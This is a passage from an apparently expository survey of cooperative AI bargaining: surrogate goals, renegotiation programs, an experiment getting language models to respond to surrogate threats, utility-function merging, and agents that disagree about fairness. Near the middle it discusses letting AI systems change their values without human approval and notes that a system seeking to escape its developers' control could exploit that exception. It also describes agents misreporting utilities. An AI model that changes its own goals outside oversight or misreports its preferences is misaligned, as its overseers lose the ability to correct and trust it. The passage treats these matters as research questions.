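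B can safely take part only if A goes on bargaining as though a failed negotiation meant a real fight. DiGiovanni calls one version of this condition *participation independence*. An agent satisfies it if its demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part in the improvement. In the example, A would have to accept $35 as before, and the simulated fight would matter only if the talks broke down.

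In the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied in 2024, renegotiation programs satisfy this condition automatically. The agents choose their programs independently, so neither can adjust its default to the other's decision, and the renegotiation step never alters the demand in the default.

An agent might still demand more from the start because it expects the other side to take part. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not the other side participates, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known beforehand that the other side would not. This agent satisfies participation independence, but if the other side stays out, the agent has made a higher demand and still faces a real conflict. A stricter condition, *foreknowledge independence*, rules this out by requiring the agent to make the same demand it would have made if it had known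 the other side would not participate. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

The same problem arises with Bob's surrogate goal. If Bob keeps control over how often his agent yields, he will tell it to refuse more often, because he no longer suffers when Alice carries out her threat. He may also do this unintentionally. An owner who tries several agents and keeps the ones that lose the least money will end up with agents that rarely give in to surrogate threats.

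It can help if Bob first gives the agent its new goal and then leaves all decisions about threats to it. The agent then has a reason to take Alice's threat seriously, because it cares about the outcome. If Bob fixes the agent's responses after arranging for the surrogate goal, he has nothing at stake when he decides. For this reason, DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

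### Choosing between improvements

The agents may also disagree about which improvement to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with two AI assistants that have to choose a meeting time for their principals, A and B. If both assistants pick the first slot, A gets a payoff of 3 and B gets 1. If both pick the second, A gets 1 and B gets 3. If both pick the third, each principal gets 1. If the assistants pick different slots, nobody meets and each principal gets 0.

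Suppose each principal expects the other's program to ask for the other's favourite slot but to give way to a program that always insists. Each then expects to do best by submitting a program that always insists, so both do. A's assistant picks the first slot, B's picks the second, and both principals get 0. Renegotiation could replace this outcome with a meeting, but A would prefer the first slot and B the second. If each program names only its principal's favourite, they fail to agree again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*, where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement.

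DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. A accepts the first slot or the third, and B accepts the second or the third. Only the third slot is in both sets, so A and B meet then and each gets a payoff of 1.

A loses nothing by accepting the third slot, because B gets only 1 from it, the same as from giving in and meeting at the first slot, and so gains nothing by holding out for it. If A also accepted the second slot, B would have a reason to refuse everything else and get 3. A can safely accept any outcome that gives B no more than B would get by conceding completely, but has a reason to refuse any that gives B more.

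The general result is that each agent gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this payoff the *Pareto meet minimum* and prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee more. In the scheduling example, it is 1 for each principal. Compared with the third slot, either the first or the second would leave one principal much better off and the other no worse off, but the principals may never agree on which of the two to choose.

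The value of this guarantee depends on how bad conflict is. If A and B are dividing the 100 hours of machine time and neither can demand more than 80, an agent that gives in completely keeps 20. It would get the same without a deal, so the guarantee adds nothing. If a failed negotiation also damaged the machine and left each agent with 5 hours, renegotiation would raise this to at least 20. Renegotiation prevents conflicts that are worse than surrender, but it may not reduce the waste from an ordinary impasse.

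The proof doesn't assume that the agents know each other's strategies or have accurate beliefs about them. It does assume that:

- both agents submit their programs at the same time and can read them exactly, including how each program would have responded to a different one;
- each agent knows how much every outcome is worth to the other;
- neither expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the safe outcomes to its set;
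- an agent that is indifferent between accepting more outcomes and accepting fewer chooses to accept more.

In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reconsiders several of these assumptions. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument does not need simultaneous commitments, though the Center on Long-Term Risk still has to check this carefully. The assumption about punishment is more doubtful, because an agent might notice only that the other side uses safe Pareto improvements, and demand more from every agent that does.

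The programs in the 2024 paper also need to be fixed, because they offer the fallback outcome even to an agent that bargains harder in response. In the scheduling example, suppose A accepts only the first slot and B accepts the first or the second. They meet at the first slot, and A gets 3. If A now adds the third slot to its set regardless of what B does, B can stop accepting the first slot without losing anything, since B gets 1 either way. A then gets 1 instead of 3. A could prevent this by offering the third slot only if B hasn't narrowed its own set in response. DiGiovanni expects such a change to work but has not yet confirmed it formally, so the published guarantee should be treated as provisional.

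A surrogate goal may avoid some of these requirements. An agent might only have to show that its goals have changed and that it now makes all the bargaining decisions, rather than prove how its program would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni lists this as an open question.

### A test with language models

The 2026 study by Oesterheld and colleagues is, to their knowledge, the first experiment on surrogate goals. They built 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user of a language model, and wrote an ordinary and a surrogate version of each threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread rumours that would cost the restaurant a certain sum. In the surrogate version, ScamCo threatens to burn the same sum of its own money.

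They compared four ways to make a model respond to both versions alike:

- **A single prompt** explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning**, or further training, teaches the model to answer a surrogate threat as it would have answered the ordinary one.
- **A three-step method** gives the model three separate tasks. It first decides whether a text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten text without seeing the original.
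- **A variant of the three-step method** uses a model that has had extra training in rewriting threats.

The separation in the three-step method matters because a model that identifies a threat as a surrogate may also infer that the user faces no real harm, and refuse. In the last step, the model receives only an ordinary threat. Its preferences have not changed, and it may never be shown the threat to burn money, yet the whole system behaves as if it had the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni likewise argues in theory that a target can use the method without changing its preferences more broadly, because what matters to the threatener is how readily the target gives in.

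Oesterheld and colleagues first had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models refused every threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. In the final prompts, they asked the models not to do this, and the models then responded to real threats in a wider range of ways.

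To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat with how often the modified system gave in to the surrogate threat. They squared the difference between the two rates and averaged it over the scenarios. If the unmodified model gave in 70 percent of the time and the modified system 60 percent, the squared difference is 0.01.

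Samples this small make even identical models look different. Two models that both give in half the time would show an average squared difference of 0.025 by chance. The researchers corrected for this, so some of their estimates are slightly negative. A true average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which nobody had made a threat but a model could stop money from burning. A model with a badly implemented surrogate goal might, for instance, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest.

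| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Much worse than the others | Just over 5% if the model reasons step by step, over 10% if it doesn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step method has few side effects because it passes text on unchanged unless the text contains a surrogate threat. Both this method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

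The evidence comparing fine-tuning with the three-step method is weaker than the ranking suggests. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and on that model the three-step method produced valid responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats. The gap between both methods and the single prompt is more convincing because it was large and appeared across different models.

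The study appeared in April 2026, two years after the researchers had done the fine-tuning, and by then GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were far behind the leading systems. The study doesn't show whether newer models would follow a single prompt better or would be quicker to notice that a surrogate threat is harmless and refuse it.

### Rivals that ignore the new goal

The experiment measured only how the target responds to threats. No scenario included a rival that could choose between threats, so the results are no evidence that real rivals would redirect their threats toward the surrogate goal. A rival might not know about the surrogate goal, might not believe the target has it, or might have its own reasons to prefer the original threat.

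If a rival ignores the surrogate goal, Bob loses only the effort of setting it up, provided that his agent still responds to ordinary threats as it did before. In the experiment, fine-tuning and the three-step method met this condition well, but the single prompt did not.

Convincing a rival is harder, because with the three-step method Alice would have to check the instructions and the code that connect the steps, and make sure that Bob cannot overrule the result. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future studies could let other agents make the threats and measure how much they can extract with surrogate threats and with ordinary ones. If surrogate threats earned these agents much less, they would have good reason to keep using ordinary ones.

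Real threats may also lack an obvious harmless equivalent. Hostile advertising might hurt a third business as well as Bob's, but burning money would not, so the third business might react only to the first threat. Bob's agent could answer hostile advertising with its own campaign, but it has no comparable answer to burning money. In such cases, it isn't clear what it would mean to respond to both threats in the same way.

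### Decisions that rule the method out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, since all sides gain from them, but is not confident that they will still be able to. A system that hastily commits to carrying out an ordinary threat, or to ignoring every surrogate threat, cannot take part later. Developers could also accidentally remove the option, even for a system that reasons well about these methods. DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about them.

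Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against the system drifting from what they intended, but it also forbids the system to adopt a surrogate goal by itself. Usually the system could ask for permission, but in DiGiovanni's example it cannot, because a war between AI systems has wiped out humanity. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk.

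But the exception would let the system judge whether a change of values counts as a surrogate goal and whether it is unable to reach anyone. A system that wanted to escape its developers' control would have a reason to answer yes to both. Developers could reduce this risk by approving a specific surrogate goal while they can still inspect the system. This would also put the goal in place before the system makes its first demand.

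## Agents that merge their utility functions

A surrogate goal makes a failed negotiation less harmful, but the two sides still have different goals. Two AI systems might instead end their conflict by agreeing to pursue the same goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list, compared them to two companies that can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and forgo some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep making sure that its managers and staff serve its owners.

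Two AI systems could merge by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing over all their information and assets to it. Each would need to check the successor only once, during construction. If both systems can rewrite themselves, they could instead each adopt the combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm that they had. Dai suggested that any society of AI systems might eventually merge into one, although self-rewriting systems might stop merging when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

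### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding up utilities may look arbitrary, but a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) states the theorem for two principals who share an agent and choose its *policy*, a complete plan for what it will do in every situation. If the principals agree on how likely each outcome is under each policy, then every efficient policy maximises

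w_A·E[U_A] + w_B·E[U_B]

for some fixed weights w_A and w_B, where E[U_A] and E[U_B] are the principals' expected utilities.

To prove this, we can plot every policy as a point, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The agent can choose between two policies at random, so every point on the straight line between them is also available, which makes the region of available points convex. At any efficient point, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

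The theorem assumes that both principals judge gambles by expected utility and share the same beliefs, and that the agent can randomise. It doesn't determine the weights, and a policy that serves A and ignores B can also be efficient.

Suppose A and B have 100 units of machine time and 100 units of data to divide. A values a unit of machine time at 3 and a unit of data at 1, and B values them at 1 and 3. If they halve both, each gets 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200. A successor that maximises the weighted sum gives each resource to whichever agent adds more to the total. With weights that add up to 1, the results are:

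| Weight on A | Machine time goes to | Data goes to | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | B | B | 0 | 400 |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | A | B | 300 | 300 |
| Above 3/4 | A | A | 400 | 0 |

Equal weights give each agent 300. Any weights between a quarter and three quarters give the same result, so the agents hardly need to argue about the exact weights.

If each agent started with half of everything, they could also reach this division by swapping 50 units of data for 50 units of machine time. A merger helps more when the agents will face many decisions they can't foresee. The language models in ContractSim rarely wrote clauses for unexpected events. A successor would not need such clauses, because it could apply the same weights to whatever happened.

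### One resource and a dispute over weights

The weighted sum works much less well for the original 100 hours of machine time, where each agent values every hour equally. If A gets x hours, the sum is w_A·x + w_B·(100 − x). The successor therefore gives all 100 hours to the agent with the larger weight, even if the difference is slight. The other agent gets nothing, which is worse than its no-deal outcome of 20 hours, so it would refuse to merge. With equal weights, the sum is the same for every division, and the successor has no reason to prefer 50–50 to 100–0.

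Equal weights also mean nothing until the agents agree on units. If they measure A's utility in hours and B's in minutes, an hour for B counts 60 times as much as an hour for A, and B gets everything.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists no-deal outcomes and ties of this kind among the problems for a full theory of negotiation to solve. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that each set of weights has a single best result. Suppose the successor values x hours for either agent at x − 0.001x², so that each additional hour is worth slightly less than the last. Equal weights now give 50 hours each, but A gets 59 hours with 51 percent of the weight and 68 with 52 percent. The agents would argue as hard over one percentage point as over nine hours, and they could race to lock in a weight just as they could race to lock in a demand.

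When only one agent's goal can be achieved, the agents can also use a lottery to choose between them. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI system that wants to turn at least 60 percent of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to do the same with staples. As with the two sixty-hour jobs, only one can succeed. A successor that weighted the two goals equally would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, however small the difference. If the agents knew in advance which goal that was, the agent with the other goal would refuse to merge. Dai thought that each would insist on close to an even chance, though an agent that would do badly enough without a deal might accept less.

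Harsanyi's theorem still holds in this case. With suitable weights, the successor is indifferent between the two goals, and a lottery between them maximises the weighted sum of utilities as well as either goal. But a successor that maximises this sum has no reason to hold the lottery. Dai concluded that two systems that follow standard decision theory might refuse to merge into a third that also follows it, yet agree to merge into one that doesn't. They could avoid this problem by drawing lots first and building a successor with the winner's utility function, as long as the loser couldn't back out before the handover.

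The successor could instead maximise the product of the agents' gains over no deal, as in the Nash bargaining solution. This gives each agent 50 of the 100 hours without any weights. For the sixty-hour jobs, a coin toss to choose between them scores highest, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. However, the successor must apply the rule once, to its whole plan, then keep to it. If it recalculated after the toss, finishing either job would score 1 × 0 = 0 and another toss would score 0.25, so it would keep tossing and never start a job.

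### When the agents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires shared beliefs, but agents with different utility functions may also have different beliefs. In Critch's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will look red to the robot, while Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green.

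If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot with fixed weights would never carry it out. Whatever the colour, such a robot gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if her weight is below one third, and halves it otherwise.

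Critch proved that an efficient policy must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal. It must also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

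The proof treats the shared agent as a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, Alice's beliefs are true and her utility function is the right one to maximise. In the other, the same holds for Bob's beliefs and utility function. The starting weights are the agent's initial probabilities for the two worlds, which it updates as it would any other belief. If the principals have the same beliefs, every observation is equally likely in both worlds, so the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

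Averaging the principals' beliefs instead can prevent a merger. In another of Dai's examples, two AI systems find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3, and each attempt to open the safe costs a dollar, which they could use elsewhere for a value of 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination, so it expects 2.7 from trying its own. A successor with averaged beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance of working. It would expect 1.35 from an attempt, less than the 2 it would give up, so it would try neither combination, and the two systems would refuse to merge. Under Critch's rule, the successor could try both, with each system paying for and benefiting from the attempt it believes in.

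"Efficient" here means efficient by each principal's own beliefs, and Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. Under the bet, one of them gets the whole cake and their utilities add up to 30, whereas halving it gives a total of 40. If the two colours are in fact equally likely, each averages 15 under the bet, 5 less than if they halved the cake.

Critch assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own as much as they want to. This is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't. Critch suggests that Alice might then give up some of her weight in exchange for what Bob knows.

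### A shared agent on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a small agent that follows this rule. It moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake, and its two principals want it to reach different goals. Principal 1 believes the agent's moves always succeed, while Principal 2 believes the ice makes one move in five go wrong.

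In a world where moves always succeed, the agent first headed for Principal 2's goal. After eight successful moves, it turned towards Principal 1's. Principal 1 had considered each success certain and Principal 2 had given it a probability of 0.8, so eight successes multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1/0.8⁸, or about six. In a slippery world, the agent's first move went wrong. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to Principal 2's goal.

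No later observation can raise a weight of zero, so a principal that is certain of something risks permanently losing all its influence if it is wrong.

The experiment illustrates the theorem rather than testing it, because Desai and colleagues calculated the agent's policy by combining the two worlds as the theorem prescribes. The experiment also doesn't show that people would agree to such an arrangement. One referee of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that they would, because people often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours the other side.

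### Reasons to misreport

A successor needs accurate utility functions, but the agents may gain by supplying false ones. In the example with machine time and data, suppose the weights are equal and A reports values of 12 and 4 instead of 3 and 1. This doesn't change A's ranking of outcomes, but its reported value for data exceeds B's value of 3, so A gets everything.

The agents could prevent this by requiring each agent's two values to add up to 4, but A can still lie about their ratio. Suppose B values machine time at 3.5 and data at 0.5. If A is honest, B gets the machine time and A gets the data, which is worth 100 to A. If A reports 3.6 and 0.4, A gets the machine time instead, which is worth 300 to A. B's utility falls from 350 to 50, so the lie also reduces their total utility.

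Critch mentions a simpler lie, in which an agent exaggerates how well it would do without a deal to get a larger weight. Under the Nash solution, an agent with a better no-deal outcome gets a larger share, so the lie would increase the agent's share if B believed it.

Shifting weights doesn't always encourage principals to report their beliefs accurately, though another of the paper's referees thought it would at least do that, since weight moves towards whoever predicts best. Suppose Alice and Bob both think there is a 10 percent chance that the cake will look red. If both say so, the robot always halves the cake and Alice gets 20. If Alice claims the chance is 25 percent, her weight rises to 0.25/0.35, or 71 percent, when the cake looks red, and she gets all of it. When it looks green, her weight falls only to 45 percent and she still gets half. She averages 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, while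 Bob averages 18.

Inspection could expose a false report, but it would not help against an agent that changed its preferences before the merger. An owner who can send a tough delegate to bargain can also send one that values machine time at 3.6 and data at 0.4, and inspectors would find that it holds those values.

### What present systems could merge

The proposal also assumes that each system has a utility function to contribute. Leskelä associates mergers with highly transparent agents whose goals have a compact formal representation. Today's large neural networks don't fit that description. Language models receive many of their goals as written instructions and don't reliably act on them. In ContractSim, for example, Gemini 3.6 Flash broke contracts as a caterer even though this lowered the payoff it was meant to maximise. Combining two models' instructions would be easy, but the successor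 might not maximise the combined goal.

Leskelä thinks this could change if advanced systems redesign themselves to be easier to understand, partly so that they can make more deals. Early systems would then be poor at commitment despite their other abilities, but their successors would be much better at it.

Dai expected the successor to be easier to verify than an existing system. This is plausible for its code, since both sides can watch it being built. But they also have to know that it will pursue the agreed utility function in situations neither has foreseen, and if the successor is a large neural network, building it from scratch doesn't make that easier to verify. Each side must also check that the other has handed over everything, since A could secretly keep back 30 hours of machine time and still benefit from its share of the rest.

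Developers may also object to merging. A rule against changing values without human approval could stop a system from adopting a surrogate goal, and would also stop it from merging on its own initiative.

### Commitment at the handover

A merger replaces many later promises with one irrevocable act. In the two-week example based on Powell's work, it would make a deal possible, because A could not use its stronger position in the second week once both agents had handed everything over to a successor. This works only if A cannot take its assets back after the first week.

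Agents that rewrite themselves face a similar risk if one changes before the other. Suppose A goes first and comes to value B's hours as much as its own. B can then claim all 100 hours, and A will have no reason to object. Once both have changed, they rank outcomes the same way, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. The agents therefore need a commitment or a reliable third party only until both have changed.

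Unlike agents that merge their utility functions, owners who share an agent keep their original ones. Critch and Russell note that bets built into a contract help only if the principals are still willing to uphold it once the bets are settled. To examine how tempted the losing principal might be to leave, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's route, using that principal's own beliefs. In the world where moves always succeed, Principal 2 kept expecting a good result until the agent turned away from its goal, and then its expectations fell sharply. In the slippery world, Principal 1 lost all hope after the first move.

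From then on, the losing principal has nothing to gain from the shared agent and would switch it off if that offered any advantage. The principals could prevent this by building an agent that neither can switch off alone, but then neither could stop it alone if it turned out to pursue the wrong goal.

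## Learning agents that disagree about fairness

Two agents that merge must first agree on how to weight their interests, but agents trained by different developers may meet without such an agreement, each having learned its own way of balancing them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation with small learning agents. It finds that two agents can both be trained to cooperate, and both aim at an outcome that many people would call fair, yet still end up with nothing.

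### Two fair outcomes

A *welfare function* is a rule that gives each outcome a single score for the group, calculated from the payoffs of everyone in it. Suppose A and B want to go to a concert together, and each has to choose between Bach and Stravinsky without knowing the other's choice. Their payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
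| **A chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are efficient outcomes, since moving from one to the other always hurts somebody. If A and B can see the same coin, they can also toss it to choose between the concerts, which is worth 3 to A and 1.5 to B on average. Three common welfare functions score these options differently:

| Rule | How it scores an outcome | Bach | Stravinsky | Coin toss |
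|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the payoffs | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Egalitarian | Smaller of the two payoffs | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash | Product of the gains over no deal | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

If A follows the utilitarian rule and B the egalitarian one, A goes to Bach, B goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0. They can fail to coordinate without being selfish. If A follows the egalitarian rule and B the utilitarian one, each chooses the concert the other prefers, and they again end up in different places.

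Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. It doesn't arise in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious target. It is also easy to avoid in a symmetric game, for example if the two concerts had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). A fair coin toss would treat both players alike, so it would be acceptable under any impartial rule, meaning one whose score stays the same when the players' names are swapped.

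Impartiality can rule out some claims even when the game is not symmetric. Suppose one efficient outcome pays the two players 15 and 10, and the other pays them 1 and 11. An impartial rule scores 1 and 11 the same as 11 and 1, and both players do worse with 11 and 1 than with 15 and 10. No impartial rule can favour the second outcome, so an agent that insists on it cannot claim to be following one. In the concert example, by contrast, each side can cite a respectable principle.

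The clash depends partly on treating the two agents' payoffs as comparable. If we measured B's payoffs in units half as large, one concert would give A 4 and B 2, the other would give A 2 and B 4, and the game would be symmetric. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, unlike the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, need no common unit, and both select the coin toss here. But agents that don't compare utilities can still disagree, as Kokotajlo's two AI systems did when one used the Nash rule and the other used Kalai–Smorodinsky.

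### Training apart and meeting later

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games. A repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game (which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs also played) each had a single obvious way to cooperate. The other two games were asymmetric bargaining problems, one of which was a repeated version of the concert game.

The last was a new version of the Coin Game in which two coins appear at a time. One is a cooperation coin, which the players can collect only by moving onto it together and which rewards one of them more than the other. The second is a disagreement coin, which only the player of its colour can collect. Always collecting the cooperation coins gives the highest total reward. A rule that also accounts for equality lets the player who gains less occasionally take a disagreement coin as compensation.

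The agents learned by one of two methods:

- **Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).** An ordinary learning agent treats the other agent's behaviour as given. A LOLA agent also estimates how its own behaviour will change what the other learns next, and adjusts to take advantage of this. Nobody gives it a welfare function.
- **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat.** The agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the opponent by minimising its reward. It starts with the first and switches to the second for a time if it detects that the opponent has gained by departing from the cooperative policy.

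For the second method, they used the utilitarian rule and an inequity-averse one, which scores an outcome as

V_A + V_B − β·E|e_A − e_B|

where V_A and V_B are the agents' expected total rewards, e_A and e_B are running totals in which older rewards count for less, and β sets the penalty for inequality.

They then compared pairs of agents that had trained together (*self-play*) with pairs whose members came from separate training runs (*cross-play*). To avoid judging the results by only one side's standard, they scored each pair under both rules and kept the higher score. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible under at least one rule.

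In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than in self-play if they followed the same rule, and much worse if they followed different ones. LOLA agents were given no rule, but those from different runs still often failed to meet in the concert game because some runs had settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky.

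These agents failed because each had learned its part of a different agreement. Private information and commitment problems, the causes that Fearon and Powell stressed, do not explain these failures, since each agent knew the other's rewards and, in the concert game, neither could gain by breaking an agreement.

In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents didn't treat the clash as a defection, but they had no other way to respond to it, so they kept failing to coordinate. In the new Coin Game, they sometimes treated it as a defection and punished an opponent that was only following a different impartial rule.

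### Agents that accept more than one rule

Stastny and colleagues therefore built *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. Such an agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If the opponent seems to be following another function on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions, so that it doesn't punish an opponent who honestly disagrees about fairness.

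When both agents accept both rules and pick each with equal probability, each new pick has a 50% chance of producing a match, so they need two picks on average. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

The table gives cross-play scores for the new Coin Game:

| First player accepts | Second player: utilitarian only | Second player: inequity-averse only | Second player: both |
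|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst score, 0.12, occurs when the first player is a strict utilitarian and the second is strictly inequity-averse. Making the second player flexible raises it to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raises it to 0.91.

When the players swap these two rules, the score is 0.92, so different rules do not always cause a clash. This is probably because the first player gains more from the cooperation coins. A second player whose rule favors compensation therefore takes disagreement coins, and a utilitarian first player punishes it. After the swap, the first player would allow the second some compensation, but the utilitarian second player never takes any.

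The scores measure how well the pair did by the more favourable rule, so they don't show who gained. The set of agents was also somewhat selected, because in the concert game Stastny and colleagues discarded agents that were trained on the utilitarian rule but learned the egalitarian outcome. Nearly all LOLA agents in the new Coin Game learned fairly equal outcomes, so that combination of algorithm and game was a weak test of what happens when rules differ.

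### What flexibility costs

A partner can exploit a flexible agent by being inflexible. An agent that accepts both rules will end up following the inequity-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else. In the concert game, suppose A has to choose between accepting both rules and insisting on the utilitarian one, while B can accept both or insist on the egalitarian one. Once they have settled on a rule, and if two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either, their average payoffs per round are:

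| | B accepts both | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This has the same structure as the race to lock in a demand for 60 hours. Here too, insisting is the better choice if the chance that the other side will insist is below one third. A developer who expects others to build flexible agents therefore has a reason to build a rigid one.

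An agent can also be partly flexible. Suppose A picks the utilitarian rule 80 percent of the time. If B picks each rule half of the time, they still match on half of their attempts, and A gets its favourite rule in 80 percent of the matches. If B is equally biased towards the egalitarian rule, they match on only 32 percent of attempts, so they need about three attempts on average instead of two, and each gets its favourite rule in half of the matches.

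Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can remove this trade-off. Suppose two utilitarian agents are in equilibrium with each other, and so are two egalitarian ones. If a utilitarian A meets an egalitarian B, A can't get more than the 2 per round it would get in the egalitarian equilibrium. Otherwise an egalitarian A would gain by switching to the utilitarian strategy, and the egalitarian pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, B can't get more than the 1 it would get in the utilitarian equilibrium. These limits are what each agent would get by giving in, and here they equal the minimum that renegotiation programs can guarantee. An agent that gets more than this against partners with other rules is no longer part of an equilibrium, so some partner can take advantage of it.

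These agents adapt the standard they will accept. When A switches rules, its payoffs stay at 4 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky, and its owner would still prefer Bach. The agent has changed which efficient outcome it will help bring about. This is closer to a concession than to a change of preferences, although A concedes a principle rather than a number of hours. A change in underlying utility would mean that A had come to value the Stravinsky concert more for itself, which the method does not require.

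The study is early work, presented at workshops of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Its agents were small, and the researchers wrote the list of rules and the procedure for switching between them by hand. Stastny and colleagues suggested that later agents might discuss the principles behind the rules and agree on one. They also noted that agents may disagree about facts as well as fairness, as Alice and Bob did about the colour of the cake.

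*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) posed the problem to language models using a variant of the board game Diplomacy. In a simplified version, two players border the same neutral province. All the players could disband their armies and live in peace with either neighbour holding the province. Both arrangements are efficient equilibria, but each neighbour prefers to hold the province itself, so the players have to negotiate over which arrangement to adopt.

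### Trading chips

A language model usually has no explicit welfare function, but it can still have different bargaining habits from people or other programs. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a specialised statistical program.

Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. On its turn, a player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was picked at random to make the trade. Players could not make binding agreements about later turns. Qian and colleagues had people play 144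 games, then repeated each game from the same starting positions with groups of language models and groups of statistical agents.

The statistical agents were Bayesian, so they assigned probabilities to the other players' possible values and updated those probabilities after every response. They proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves and accepted any trade that left them better off.

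The table shows how much of the greatest possible surplus each kind of group achieved. A planner who knew everyone's values could reach 100 percent without making anybody worse off.

| Colours in play | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents' lead over people was statistically significant with three or four colours but not with two. People and GPT-4o did about equally well throughout.

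In the three-colour game, people whose offers were accepted gave an average of 1.04 chips for each chip they received, and gained $1.21 per trade. GPT-4o gave 1.77 chips and gained $0.44. The Bayesian agents gave 0.94 chips and gained $3.17, but other players often rejected their offers. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of about 30 cents when its offers were accepted, although it was instructed never to propose a trade at a loss.

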